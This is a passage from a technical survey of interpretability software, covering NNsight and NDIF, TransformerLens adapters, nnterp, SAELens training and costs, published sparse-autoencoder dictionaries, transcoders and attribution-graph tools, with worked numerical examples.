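NNsight does not allow cycles in the graph, so an intervention's getter cannot read a value that depends on the operation its setter changes. For example, a researcher cannot use the output of layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20's output depends on layer 5. The researcher can instead save the output of layer 20 in one run and write it into layer 5 in a second run.

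Because the graph is separate from the model, a researcher can add `remote=True` to the code and NNsight will send the graph to NDIF. NDIF handles requests for the same model one after another and applies each researcher's changes only during that researcher's run, so the next user gets the original model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast NDIF with Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic that lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. That code could interfere with other people's experiments, so every Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model.

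Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed both ways of working on activation patching with 32 example prompts:

| Model | Loading, own machine | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

NDIF saves the loading time but adds a delay to each request. On these figures, a researcher with suitable hardware finishes sooner on the local machine if the experiment is repeated nine or more times with the 8-billion-weight model, or 114 or more times with the 70-billion-weight model. NDIF mainly benefits people who lack such hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a model of 530 billion weights that occupies a terabyte of GPU memory. Even a group with enough processors has to write code to divide such a model among them.

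NNsight has since changed how it executes the block. According to the package page for version 0.6.2, the library captures the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread, which pauses at each request for an activation until the model has computed it. This lets the researcher work with real numbers instead of placeholders. However, the code has to request activations in the order the model computes them, so requesting layer 5 before layer 2 fails. The original argument that strangers could safely share a model relied on sending a restricted graph, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a version that runs a user's Python code.

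### Why TransformerLens rewrote every model

NNsight leaves a model as its developers wrote it, including their names for its parts. Most open models come through Hugging Face, a company that hosts a public collection of models and maintains the standard code for running them. In that code, the list of layers is called `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama, so an NNsight script written for one fails on the other until someone changes the names.

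The first two versions of TransformerLens avoided this problem by using their own single implementation of the transformer, with a fixed set of named hook points. To load GPT-2 or Llama, TransformerLens converted the published weights to fit that implementation. The name `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` therefore referred to the residual stream entering the first layer in every supported model, and a researcher could repeat an experiment on a second model by changing one line of code.

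The design meant that adding new models took a lot of work, because somebody had to rewrite each new architecture's computation. Larson calls this the biggest problem of the early versions and reports that support for new models fell behind the field. Converting the weights also took time. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B and NNsight took 6.0, although both then patched activations in about a third of a second. Poupart (2025) found in *TDHook* that the conversion also used extra memory, and more of it for larger models.

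A rewritten model may also give slightly different answers from the original, even if the new code is correct. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps matters. In the 16-bit format called half precision, the nearest numbers to 2,048 are 2,047 and 2,050. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s first and then adding the result to 2,048 gives 2,050.

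Such differences usually stay small, but mixture-of-experts models can magnify them. Each layer of these models has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to the few that score highest for it. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that for Mixtral, one such model, the error in the scores for possible next tokens had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision. That is small for most purposes, although an overall figure may not show the occasional token that went to a different expert.

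### Weights that TransformerLens changed on purpose

TransformerLens was also designed to alter a model's weights when loading it. These alterations left the model's predictions the same, apart from rounding, but changed some of the activations that researchers study.

One alteration concerned layer normalisation, a step that GPT-2 applies to the residual stream before each attention block and each MLP. For a vector *x* with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the step computes

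LN(*x*) = *g* ⊙ (*x* − *μ*)/*σ* + *b*,

where *g* and *b* are learned lists of numbers and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The model then multiplies the result by a matrix *W* and adds a list of numbers *c*. TransformerLens moved *g* and *b* into that next step, replacing *W* with *W*·diag(*g*) and *c* with *Wb* + *c*. The final result is the same, but a hook placed between the two steps now reads (*x* − *μ*)/*σ* without *g* and *b*.

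In a second alteration, TransformerLens adjusted the weights so that everything the model wrote to the residual stream had a mean of zero. A residual vector of (4, 6, 2), for example, became (0, 2, −2). Layer normalisation subtracts the mean anyway, so it turns both into the same vector, and the rest of the model behaves identically.

A probe may give different results for two vectors that differ only by a constant, even though the model's next normalisation removes that difference. Suppose a probe flags an answer as deceptive when the first number in the vector exceeds 2. It flags (4, 6, 2) but not (0, 2, −2), although the model is in the same state. An SAE trained on one form of the vector can likewise give wrong results on the other. Steering avoids this problem because adding the same direction to both vectors still leaves them differing only by a constant.

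A third alteration shifted the scores for possible next tokens so that their mean was zero. For example, scores of 5, 3 and 1 became 2, 0 and −2. This doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores, but it does change the raw score a researcher would report for a single token.

### Adapters around the original model

TransformerLens 3.0 wraps Hugging Face's own code with adapters. The adapter for each architecture records where the embedding, attention blocks, MLPs and normalisation steps are, and attaches hooks with standard names to them. Larson reports that the 48 supported architectures cover about 9,000 models. One adapter can serve many models because many differ only in their weights. More models will load than the maintainers have checked, so they publish a list of the models they have verified from start to finish.

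The new loader also leaves the published weights unchanged. TransformerLens's migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour, and it can catch researchers who update an old script. If they replace the old loading command with the new one, the script runs and the hook names still work, but the activations may differ from those in their earlier results. To get the old alterations back, they have to add one line:

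```python
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

Scripts that use the old loading command still behave as before, but the next major version of TransformerLens will remove the command, according to its *Model Tables*.

Contributors test each adapter by comparing its output with the original model's. This test was more informative under the old design, where it compared two separate implementations. Now the original model does the computing, so the output will usually be correct even if the adapter has attached a name to the wrong place. For example, an adapter might label the attention block's output as the MLP's. Both are vectors of the same length, and the wrong label doesn't change the model's final output unless someone intervenes, so only a test of the individual component would find the mistake.

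Some hook points also make the model slower. The fast methods for computing attention never store the full table of how much each token attends to every other token, so reading that table requires a slower method that does, called eager attention. TransformerLens switches the Apertus model family to eager attention for this reason, according to the documentation of its adapter code, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*. At release, the new loader also lacked the old option for dividing a model among several GPUs, which matters most for the largest models.

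### Standard names and how to test them

*nnterp* also combines original models with common names. It is a thin layer on top of NNsight that renames the parts of each model, so `model.layers_output[5]` refers to the output of layer 5 in GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and the other models it supports. Each model's original names still work, and researchers can use ordinary NNsight code for anything nnterp has not named.

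Each time nnterp loads a model, it checks that activations have the expected shape, that each token's attention to other tokens adds up to 1, that an intervention changes the model's output, and that skipping layers has the effect it should. *nnterp* describes these as sanity checks that can miss subtle errors. For example, an adapter that confused attention output with MLP output would probably pass the shape and intervention tests.

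The tests in nnterp caught a serious fault on the day it appeared. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's code, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return their activations directly instead of inside a container. Older scripts took item 0 of the container, which held the activations for every prompt in the batch. After the update, item 0 held only the first prompt's activations. A script that added a steering vector to item 0 of a batch of 32 prompts would now steer only the first prompt, without any error message. Averaged over the batch, the measured effect of steering would fall to about a thirty-second of its true size, and the researcher might conclude that steering doesn't work. Libraries that run the original code avoid the mismatch of rewritten models, but they inherit every change that Hugging Face makes.

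Lin's interp-engine also has 34 standard hook points, but differs from nnterp mainly in speed. By default it runs on and adds hooks to vLLM, software that companies use to serve language models to many users at once. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's code on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model. On one demonstration task with the same model, interp-engine finished about 7 times as fast with the same outputs.

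Both speeds are Lin's own measurements, and both compare interp-engine with a general-purpose library not designed for fast serving. NNsight can also run on vLLM, and a comparison with that setup would show more clearly how much interp-engine adds. Lin has published scripts for repeating the accuracy checks, which cover more than 50 models and compare interp-engine with Hugging Face and other interpretability libraries. These checks exposed wrong outputs in some of the other libraries. Having several competing access tools helps reveal such errors, since a disagreement between two tools is often the first sign that one is wrong.

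### What researchers can express with these libraries

Poupart compares seven libraries and lists NNsight, pyvene and TransformerLens as having no ready-made interpretability methods. He considers this a weakness because users must write each technique themselves, though he chose the points of comparison to show the strengths of his own library, TDHook, which has more than 25 such methods. The lack of built-in methods is reassuring on the question of entrenchment because these libraries give SAEs no direct advantage, although other people can build SAE software on top of them.

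The common methods need the following operations:

| Method | What it needs from an access library | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Read activations on many inputs | Activations must have the same form in training and use |
| Steering | Add a vector at a chosen point | Few, once the point has a name |
| Activation patching | Read in one run, write in another | One run for every place tested |
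| Attribution patching | Read activations and gradients | More memory, and software that can compute gradients |
| SAE | Read an activation, rewrite it with the dictionary, write it back | A dictionary for that model and layer |
| Study of attention patterns | Read values inside the attention block | Slower attention method |

Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching. Let *m* be a measure of the output, such as the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Replacing activation *a* with *a*′ changes *m* by approximately (*a*′ − *a*) · ∇*m*, where ∇*m* is the gradient of *m* at *a*, the rate at which *m* changes with each number in *a*. Testing 32 layers at 10 tokens takes 320 patched runs with activation patching, while the approximation takes two unpatched runs and one backward pass that computes all the gradients. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include NNsight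 code for this method, along with code for training a probe on NDIF's servers.

The choice of standard names can still favour some methods. In nnterp, the outputs of whole layers, where researchers commonly train probes and SAEs, had standard names from the start, but the nnterp paper lists access to the activations inside MLPs as future work. Those activations are the neurons' values, so a researcher could not write the experiment on three Llama neurons using nnterp's standard names. The researcher can use NNsight instead, but then has to find the neurons separately in each architecture. Adding the missing names is a small, well-defined job.

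All these libraries also require access to the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NNsight does not work on proprietary models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but argue that a company could offer the same kind of access without releasing its weights. The TransformerLens adapters were also meant to help inside companies. Under the proposal for them on Manifund, a site where researchers seek funding, they would support any PyTorch model, including private ones not on Hugging Face. Models written in JAX, an alternative to PyTorch, need separate tools such as Penzai.

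PyTorch hooks attach to modules, the named blocks that make up a network, so they can't reach a value that exists only in the middle of a module's calculation. NNsight's `source` feature partly solves this by rewriting a module's code so that researchers can reach individual operations. This access is fragile because a hook may depend on a variable name that Hugging Face's programmers can change at any time.

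### Models without attention

Mamba, a family of language models that have no attention, is a harder test of the claim that access tools are neutral. A Mamba layer carries a state *h*, a fixed-size set of numbers, from each token to the next. In simplified form, it computes

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ and *y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ,

where *x*ₜ is the input at token *t*, *y*ₜ is the output, and the model works out *A*ₜ, *B*ₜ and *C*ₜ as it reads.

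The early TransformerLens design could not support non-transformer models such as Mamba because its one built-in network was a transformer. Version 3.0 supports two Mamba architectures, but Larson describes this support as a rough proof of concept. NNsight accepts any PyTorch network, so researchers can wrap a Mamba model without waiting for an adapter.

Mamba layers add their outputs to a residual stream as transformer layers do, so probes, steering, patching and SAEs work there with little change. Methods that study attention patterns don't apply, because Mamba has none. A researcher who wants to study Mamba's memory needs the state *h*ₜ after every token, but fast implementations calculate the whole sequence of states inside a single GPU program. Hooks and NNsight's `source` feature can reach only what enters and leaves that program, so the researcher has to run a slower version of the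 model that exposes each step.

Poupart points out that image captioning and reinforcement learning often combine several networks, with several inputs and outputs, and that the popular interpretability libraries rarely suit these setups. He built TDHook for them. An AI agent that improves transformer adapters will do little to help a safety team that studies the networks controlling a robot.

### Methods that study weights or training

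Some methods examine a model's weights without running the model. For instance, a researcher can download the weights from before and after fine-tuning and subtract one set from the other to see what changed. This requires no hooks, so a library for reading activations adds almost nothing.

TransformerLens helps with more detailed work on weights because it presents the attention matrices of every supported model under the same names and in the same shape, separated by head. A researcher can multiply a head's matrices together to see which tokens the head would make more likely after attending to a given token. Before version 3.0, the library moved *g* and *b* into the next matrix by default, so this product described the head's effect without a separate correction for them. That default was convenient for studying weights but could mislead users of probes. Version 3.0 leaves the weights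 unaltered by default, and researchers who want the old behavior can turn on compatibility mode with one line of code.

Methods that study training are harder to support. A researcher who wants to know when a model became deceptive needs checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An access library can run the same probe on each checkpoint if the developer has published them. NDIF would lose most of its speed advantage, which depends on keeping a limited selection of models in memory. Loading 100 checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model on a local machine would take about 73 minutes at 43.6 seconds each, which is tolerable for a group with the right hardware.

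These tools are better suited to fine-tuning than to the original training. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show how to use NNsight to train a small set of added weights for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on NDIF, so a researcher could change a model's behaviour and inspect its activations with the same library. Tracing a behaviour back to particular training documents also requires the documents and usually a gradient for each one. NNsight can compute the gradients, but it can't supply data that a developer has kept private. More adapters and hook points would therefore do little for research held back mainly by a lack of published checkpoints and training data.

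## Sparse-autoencoder pipelines and circuit-tracing tools

A researcher can use a hook to read the numbers in an activation, but not to learn what they mean. Dictionary and circuit tools interpret those numbers with equations that assume the theory behind SAEs, so a researcher who rejects that theory can reuse only the parts of the software that don't depend on it.

### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

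An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a list of feature values *f*, and a decoder, which turns the values back into an approximate activation *x̂*:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Df* + *c*.

Here *E* and *D* are learned matrices, and *b* and *c* are learned lists of numbers. The list *f* has one entry per feature and is much longer than *x*. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up these directions in the amounts given by *f*. The function σ sets most entries of *f* to zero. In the earliest SAEs, σ was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

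Training looks for the matrices and lists that minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first part of a sparse autoencoder's training loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, is the sum of the features' absolute values multiplied by λ, a weight the researcher sets.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "car" and (0.6, 0.8) for "red car". The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly from 3 units of "red" and 4 of "car", or from 5 units of "red car". The penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favours "red car".

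The penalty also makes feature values too small. If the SAE uses *v* units of "red car", the loss is (5 − *v*)² + λ*v*, which is lowest at *v* = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE uses 4.5 units instead of 5.

Newer designs avoid this by separating how they choose the active features from how they estimate their strength. *TopK* keeps the *K* largest entries of *f* and sets the others to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which proposed TopK for language models in 2024, reports that it gives direct control over the number of active features and makes training easier to tune.

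*JumpReLU* gives each feature a learned threshold and keeps only values above it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on Google DeepMind's newest dictionaries, pairs it with a penalty on L0, the number of active features. The penalty is the same whether a feature's value is 1 or 5, so it does not shrink the value. Because L0 changes in jumps as a threshold moves, it has no usable gradient, and training has to rely on an approximate one.

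| Variant | Features that stay active | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | All with positive values | Shrinks the values |
| TopK | The *K* largest for each token | Uses the same number for simple and complex tokens |
| BatchTopK | The largest across a batch, *K* per token on average | Needs a batch during training |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | Harder to train |
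| Matryoshka BatchTopK | As in BatchTopK | Slower, with more settings to tune |

A Matryoshka SAE is designed to reduce feature absorption. If a dictionary has one feature for cities and another for Paris, the Paris feature can absorb the city direction, which lets the SAE leave the city feature off whenever the text mentions Paris. The SAE then needs one fewer active feature, but a researcher who relies on the city feature to find mentions of cities will miss Paris.

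Matryoshka training adds up the reconstruction errors from several nested sets of features, for example the first 4,096, the first 8,192 and all 16,384. If the city feature is among the first 4,096 and the Paris feature is not, the SAE has to use the city feature to represent Paris at the smallest size. However, a small inner group may have too few features to keep related concepts separate, and may mix them in one feature.

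### A training run in SAELens

*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to SAELens from Decode Research, which also runs Neuronpedia, includes an example that uses a one-layer model with 21 million weights. The researcher specifies the model, a hook point, a dataset and a dictionary size, which in this example is 16,384 features for activations of 1,024 numbers.

SAELens then streams text from Hugging Face, runs the model and collects activations at the hook point. It normally uses TransformerLens for this but can also load Hugging Face models directly. The guide recommends turning off TransformerLens's mean-centering so that the dictionary fits the original model's activations.

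Training takes 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, or about 123 million in total. The dictionary has about 34 million weights, more than the model it describes.

Some features may never become active on any text. An ordinary SAE gives such a dead feature no gradient, so the feature cannot recover. SAELens lowers the risk by raising the sparsity penalty gradually at the start, over the first 5% of steps in this example. An extra loss can also help by training dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. The Qwen team at Alibaba used an extra loss against dead features, with a weight of 1/32, for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a large set of dictionaries. The team reports that almost all of the dictionaries had at most a negligible number of dead features by the end of training.

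The features still have no names. To label one, a researcher collects texts that strongly activate it and asks a language model what they have in common. McDougall and colleagues also test the labels. They show a model some texts that activate a feature and some that don't, ask it for an explanation, and then have it use that explanation to sort a shuffled list of texts. Features that were active more often scored slightly worse.

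Finally, a SAELens function uploads the dictionary to Hugging Face. For dictionaries trained with SAELens, a settings file lets the next person copy the choices that worked. Each published dictionary therefore makes the next one easier to train, a clear case of the increasing returns in Arthur's model. Loading a published dictionary is even easier than training one. The page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, part of the Gemma Scope 2 release, shows how to do it with a single SAELens command.

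Much of this pipeline would suit other methods. The labelling procedure, for example, also works for neurons. The training step is specific to dictionaries and is where SAELens offers the most choice. Its guide covers seven SAE designs and describes three as state of the art. An agent asked to improve SAELens could easily add another design.

### The cost of one dictionary and of a full set

Decode Research says a single A100, a common data-centre GPU, can usually train a decent SAE for a real language model within hours. This is plausible for one dictionary. Llama-3.1-8B has activations of 4,096 numbers, and a large dictionary for it might have 131,072 features. The encoder and decoder would need 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 weights, or about 1.07 billion. Training uses about 16 bytes per weight to store values, gradients and running averages. The total is about 17 gigabytes, which fits on one A100.

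Storing the activations takes far more space, about 8.2 terabytes per billion tokens for a single point in the model (1 billion tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes). SAELens can avoid this by discarding activations after use, but then every new training run has to recompute the activations. Saving them is worthwhile for a researcher who wants to try many settings.

Running a network takes roughly two operations per weight per token, and training one takes roughly six. For a dictionary at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, running half the model over a billion tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, and training the dictionary takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁸. An A100 that sustains 100 trillion operations a second, about a third of its maximum, would finish both in about 40 hours.

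A researcher often doesn't know in advance which layer matters. Covering the residual stream, attention output and MLP output in all 32 layers takes 96 dictionaries. Together they have about 103 billion weights and would take 73 days to train on the same GPU. Storing all their training activations would take 786 terabytes. These totals are for only one dictionary size and one level of sparsity.

Published releases have been much bigger. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% of the compute it took to train Gemma 2 9B and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. According to Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. Those 110 petabytes are roughly 13,000 times the storage in the single-dictionary example.

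Even a large company may cover only part of a model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of sparse autoencoders trained at Alibaba on 14 GPUs. The set covers every layer of two smaller Qwen models but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Dictionaries that small groups can download

Most small groups therefore depend on whoever has already trained dictionaries for the model they study. These are four of the main open sets:

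| Set | Models | Places covered | Features per dictionary | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | 32,000 or 128,000 | Public |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion weights | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | 16,000 to 1 million | Mostly private |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 | Private |
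| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Three Qwen3 chat models | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 or 65,000 | Public |

When He and colleagues announced the last set in June 2026, they expected to release the weights within months.

Qwen-Scope describes a fix that most users could not make if they had to train the dictionary themselves. A Qwen model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen team ranked the features by how active they were on that answer, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English only.

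Companies also influence which models people study when they choose which ones to fund dictionaries for. Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. A team that wants to study refusals in chat models may prefer Gemma 3, because McDougall and colleagues adapted every dictionary to the chat version.

Downloaded dictionaries can also leave out much of an activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of Llama Scope on Wikipedia text. The measure is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. Llama Scope scored between 0.32 and 0.42, meaning it missed 32% to 42% of the variation. At layer 16, increasing the dictionary from 32,000 to 128,000 features reduced the missing share only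 from 37% to 32%. The missing part could be noise or could contain the behaviour a safety researcher is looking for.

### From features to an attribution graph

An SAE shows which features are active at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing this. A feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, and each neuron responds nonlinearly. Raising a ReLU neuron's input by 2 raises its output by 1 if the input starts at −1, but by 2 if it starts at 1. The effect of one feature on another therefore depends on the neurons' other inputs.

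They use transcoders to get around this. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder equations as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its training loss is ‖MLP(*x*) − *x̂*‖² plus a sparsity penalty. Some versions also add a matrix that maps *x* directly to the output, so the features don't have to represent the linear part of the MLP's computation.

*Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that introduced attribution graphs, uses cross-layer transcoders. A feature in an ordinary transcoder writes only to the layer where it reads, while a cross-layer feature can also write to every later layer, so one feature can replace near-copies in several layers. But the paper's 18-layer model needs 171 decoders instead of 18. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, and found that these transcoders produced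 sparser graphs.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how the software builds the graph for a single prompt. The software replaces each MLP with its transcoder and adds an error term, the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. With these errors added, the replacement model gives exactly the same answer as the original, but only for that prompt, because another prompt would produce different errors.

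Next, the software fixes the attention patterns at the values they had on the prompt. It also fixes the normalisation steps, each of which would otherwise divide by a number that depends on the whole activation. Every path between two features then becomes linear as long as it passes through no other feature. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) breaks the strength of such a link into three factors. For an earlier feature with value *a* and decoder direction *d*, and a later feature with encoder direction *e*, the contribution is

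*a* × (*e* · *Jd*),

where the matrix *J* describes how the frozen model carries a vector from the first place to the second.

In an example with invented numbers, a model is given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". If the Dallas feature has a value of 5 and *e* · *Jd* is 0.4, it contributes 5 × 0.4 = 2 to the input of a Texas feature. If other features contribute 0.6 and the error terms 0.4, the total input is 3. One backward pass computes all the contributions to one feature, so the software needs one pass for every feature in the graph.

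The errors appear in the graph as separate nodes. In the example, 0.4 of the 3 units came from something the transcoders could not describe. A researcher can't trace that part further back, because an error node has no label and no incoming links. Leaving these nodes out would make the explanation falsely appear complete.

The full graph is too large to read, so the software prunes it. By default, *circuit-tracer* considers up to 7,500 features, then keeps enough of the most influential nodes to account for 80% of the total influence and enough of the strongest links to account for 98%. The researcher groups similar features, such as several that all concern Texas, and guesses what steps the model took. In the Dallas example, the researcher guesses that the model first identifies Texas and then its capital.

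### Testing a graph by intervention

The graph describes a partly frozen replacement model, so a researcher still has to test any guess drawn from it on the real model. Lin (2025) did this for the Dallas prompt in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Suppressing the features for "capital" made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the Texas features made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature made it answer "Sacramento".

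Lin calls such results "pretty strong evidence" but not proof. They show that the model uses information about Texas and about capitals. They are weaker evidence about the links, since a different set of links between the same features could produce the same three answers.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a circuit's score can also depend on whether a test replaces a suppressed activation with its average or with zero. They cite earlier work that found this choice can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Their library, CircuitKIT, therefore reports several scores, which makes it useful for checking any circuit built from a model's own components.

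### Which models and methods circuit-tracer supports

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit-Tracer*, built the library because researchers had been using separate tools to find, display and test circuits. They tested it on models of up to 14 billion weights. Its package page now lists transcoders for larger models too:

| Model family | Sizes | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Single-layer and cross-layer |
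| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Single-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Single-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Single-layer |

Gemma 3 requires the NNsight engine, which is slower and less memory-efficient than the default TransformerLens engine and may lack some of its functions. The smallest models run on free online GPUs.

The first Gemma graphs used transcoders from Gemma Scope, as Anthropic acknowledged, so circuit tracing could start quickly by reusing an earlier release for SAE research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the main weaknesses of this approach as its dependence on feature quality and the extra computing it requires.

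Other groups have made transcoders easier to obtain. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues replicated and extended the Anthropic work across five organisations, and Lin reports that four of the teams divided up the training and testing of 11 transcoder designs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library that trains cross-layer transcoders and passes them to circuit-tracer to compute the graphs. Researchers have also applied the procedure to image generators, in *DifFRACT* (2026), and to a model that reads both images and text. Both applications still use the same kind of dictionary.

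Even for people who accept that theory, the frozen attention patterns limit what a graph can explain. A graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last word of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". The OpenMOSS research group has extended circuit tracing to explain attention as well. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how Neuronpedia added the extension for one model, Qwen3-1.7B.

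OpenMOSS replaces attention layers with a sparse substitute called LORSA. The graph shows LORSA features as triangles and transcoder features as circles. OpenMOSS also traces attention scores to pairs of features. Before normalisation, the score between two tokens with vectors *x* and *y* has the form *xᵀMy*, where *M* is a matrix from the model. If *x* and *y* are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. The display lists the pairs that contributed most, such as a "which state?" feature at the last word and a "Texas city" feature at "Dallas".

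*ADAG* (2026) builds attribution graphs from the model's own MLP neurons instead of dictionary features. Its software runs the model normally but makes the backward pass linear, scores each neuron's effect on the output, and keeps the neurons that score above a threshold. It then groups and labels them automatically. A researcher who agrees with Cammarata that neurons already have clear meanings could therefore use attribution graphs without training transcoders.

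### Assumptions in the equations

The decoder represents each concept as a direction. A model might instead represent the days of the week as seven points on a circle, so that moving a fixed distance around it means adding a day. An SAE could learn a separate, correctly labeled feature for each day, but the list of features would still not show the circle that the model uses to calculate which day comes two days after Saturday. McDougall and colleagues list the search for concepts that are not directions as an open problem, so nobody knows how much SAEs miss by representing concepts this way. Simpler methods such as linear probes and steering vectors have the same limitation, because they also represent a concept as one direction.

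Another objection, similar to Cammarata's, is that the model's neurons already provide the directions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes this objection in its subtitle, "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise".

The sparsity penalty is based on the assumption that only a few concepts are active at once. In the example at the start, the SAE used one feature for "red car" instead of separate features for "red" and "car" because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two. It would have done so even if the model handled colour and object separately. Researchers have seen SAEs combine concepts this way in toy models, and McDougall and colleagues ask whether they do the same in real ones.

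Researchers also choose the number of active features. "Sparse but Wrong" argues that training with the wrong number yields incorrect features. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post by the same writers, describes a newer design that they added to SAELens. The post reports that this design can keep its thresholds near the right values even when too many features are active, so better training may solve part of the problem.

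SAELens now includes a test with 16,000 artificial features, which lets researchers compare the features an SAE finds with those actually in the data. The test is a good way to catch a faulty SAE design, and Chanin has had Claude use it to try to improve SAEs. But its makers built the data from features, so a high score isn't evidence that a language model's activations are also made of features.

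Finally, the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, measured by squared error. This error depends on how large an activation is, which may have little to do with its effect on the model's answer. A direction that marks deception could be small and still determine what the model does, and an SAE could drop it with almost no increase in the loss. When He and colleagues doubled the number of active features in their SAEs from 80 to 160, the share of variation captured hardly changed, yet the language model generally performed better when it ran on the reconstructed activations.

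One remedy is to also penalise changes in the model's output during training, which McDougall and colleagues did for a few of their dictionaries in a short extra round. This makes a dictionary less likely to drop something important, but it doesn't show that each feature is a concept the model uses. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of a good SAE. Direct comparisons are needed to determine whether SAEs are more useful than simpler methods.

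### Reusing the tools for a weight-sparse transformer

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes training a transformer in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. This is meant to make the model's parts readable through training itself, instead of requiring a dictionary afterwards. Neuronpedia worked with OpenAI to display one of these models, which writes Python code, so the project tests in practice whether the site can serve a rival approach.

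Lin and colleagues found that three existing parts did not work well enough:

| Part | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Feature page | Negative activations have meanings of their own | A page with the strongest positive and negative examples side by side |
| Labelling prompt | Produced vague labels such as "snippets of code" | A prompt for Python, with labels such as "for loop and its iterable" |
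| Example texts | Contained comments and names that the model had never learned | An existing Python dataset, simplified to remove them |

The page had to change to show both positive and negative activations. One neuron, for example, has its strongest positive activations on the keyword `for` and its strongest negative ones on the function `sorted`, so a page that showed only positive values would hide half of what it responds to. The same change would help with ordinary neurons, since Cammarata also treated the two signs separately in his audit.

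The site carried over, as did the practice of collecting the texts that activate a unit most strongly and asking a language model to label them, because neither depends on how the unit was found. The displays for attribution graphs did not carry over, and Neuronpedia built a new viewer that shows how neurons read from and write to the residual stream. The viewer covers only the MLPs, and Lin and colleagues caution that the work is not yet fully validated.

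SAELens had no obvious role, because the units being studied are the model's own. But OpenAI's researchers also wanted to explain ordinary models, so they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. Each bridge has an encoder that keeps only the largest values and a linear decoder, and the researchers note that it can be viewed as an SAE. The training goal is different, because the activations on the sparse side have to match those of a working model. Someone building bridges could still reuse much of the code written for SAEs.

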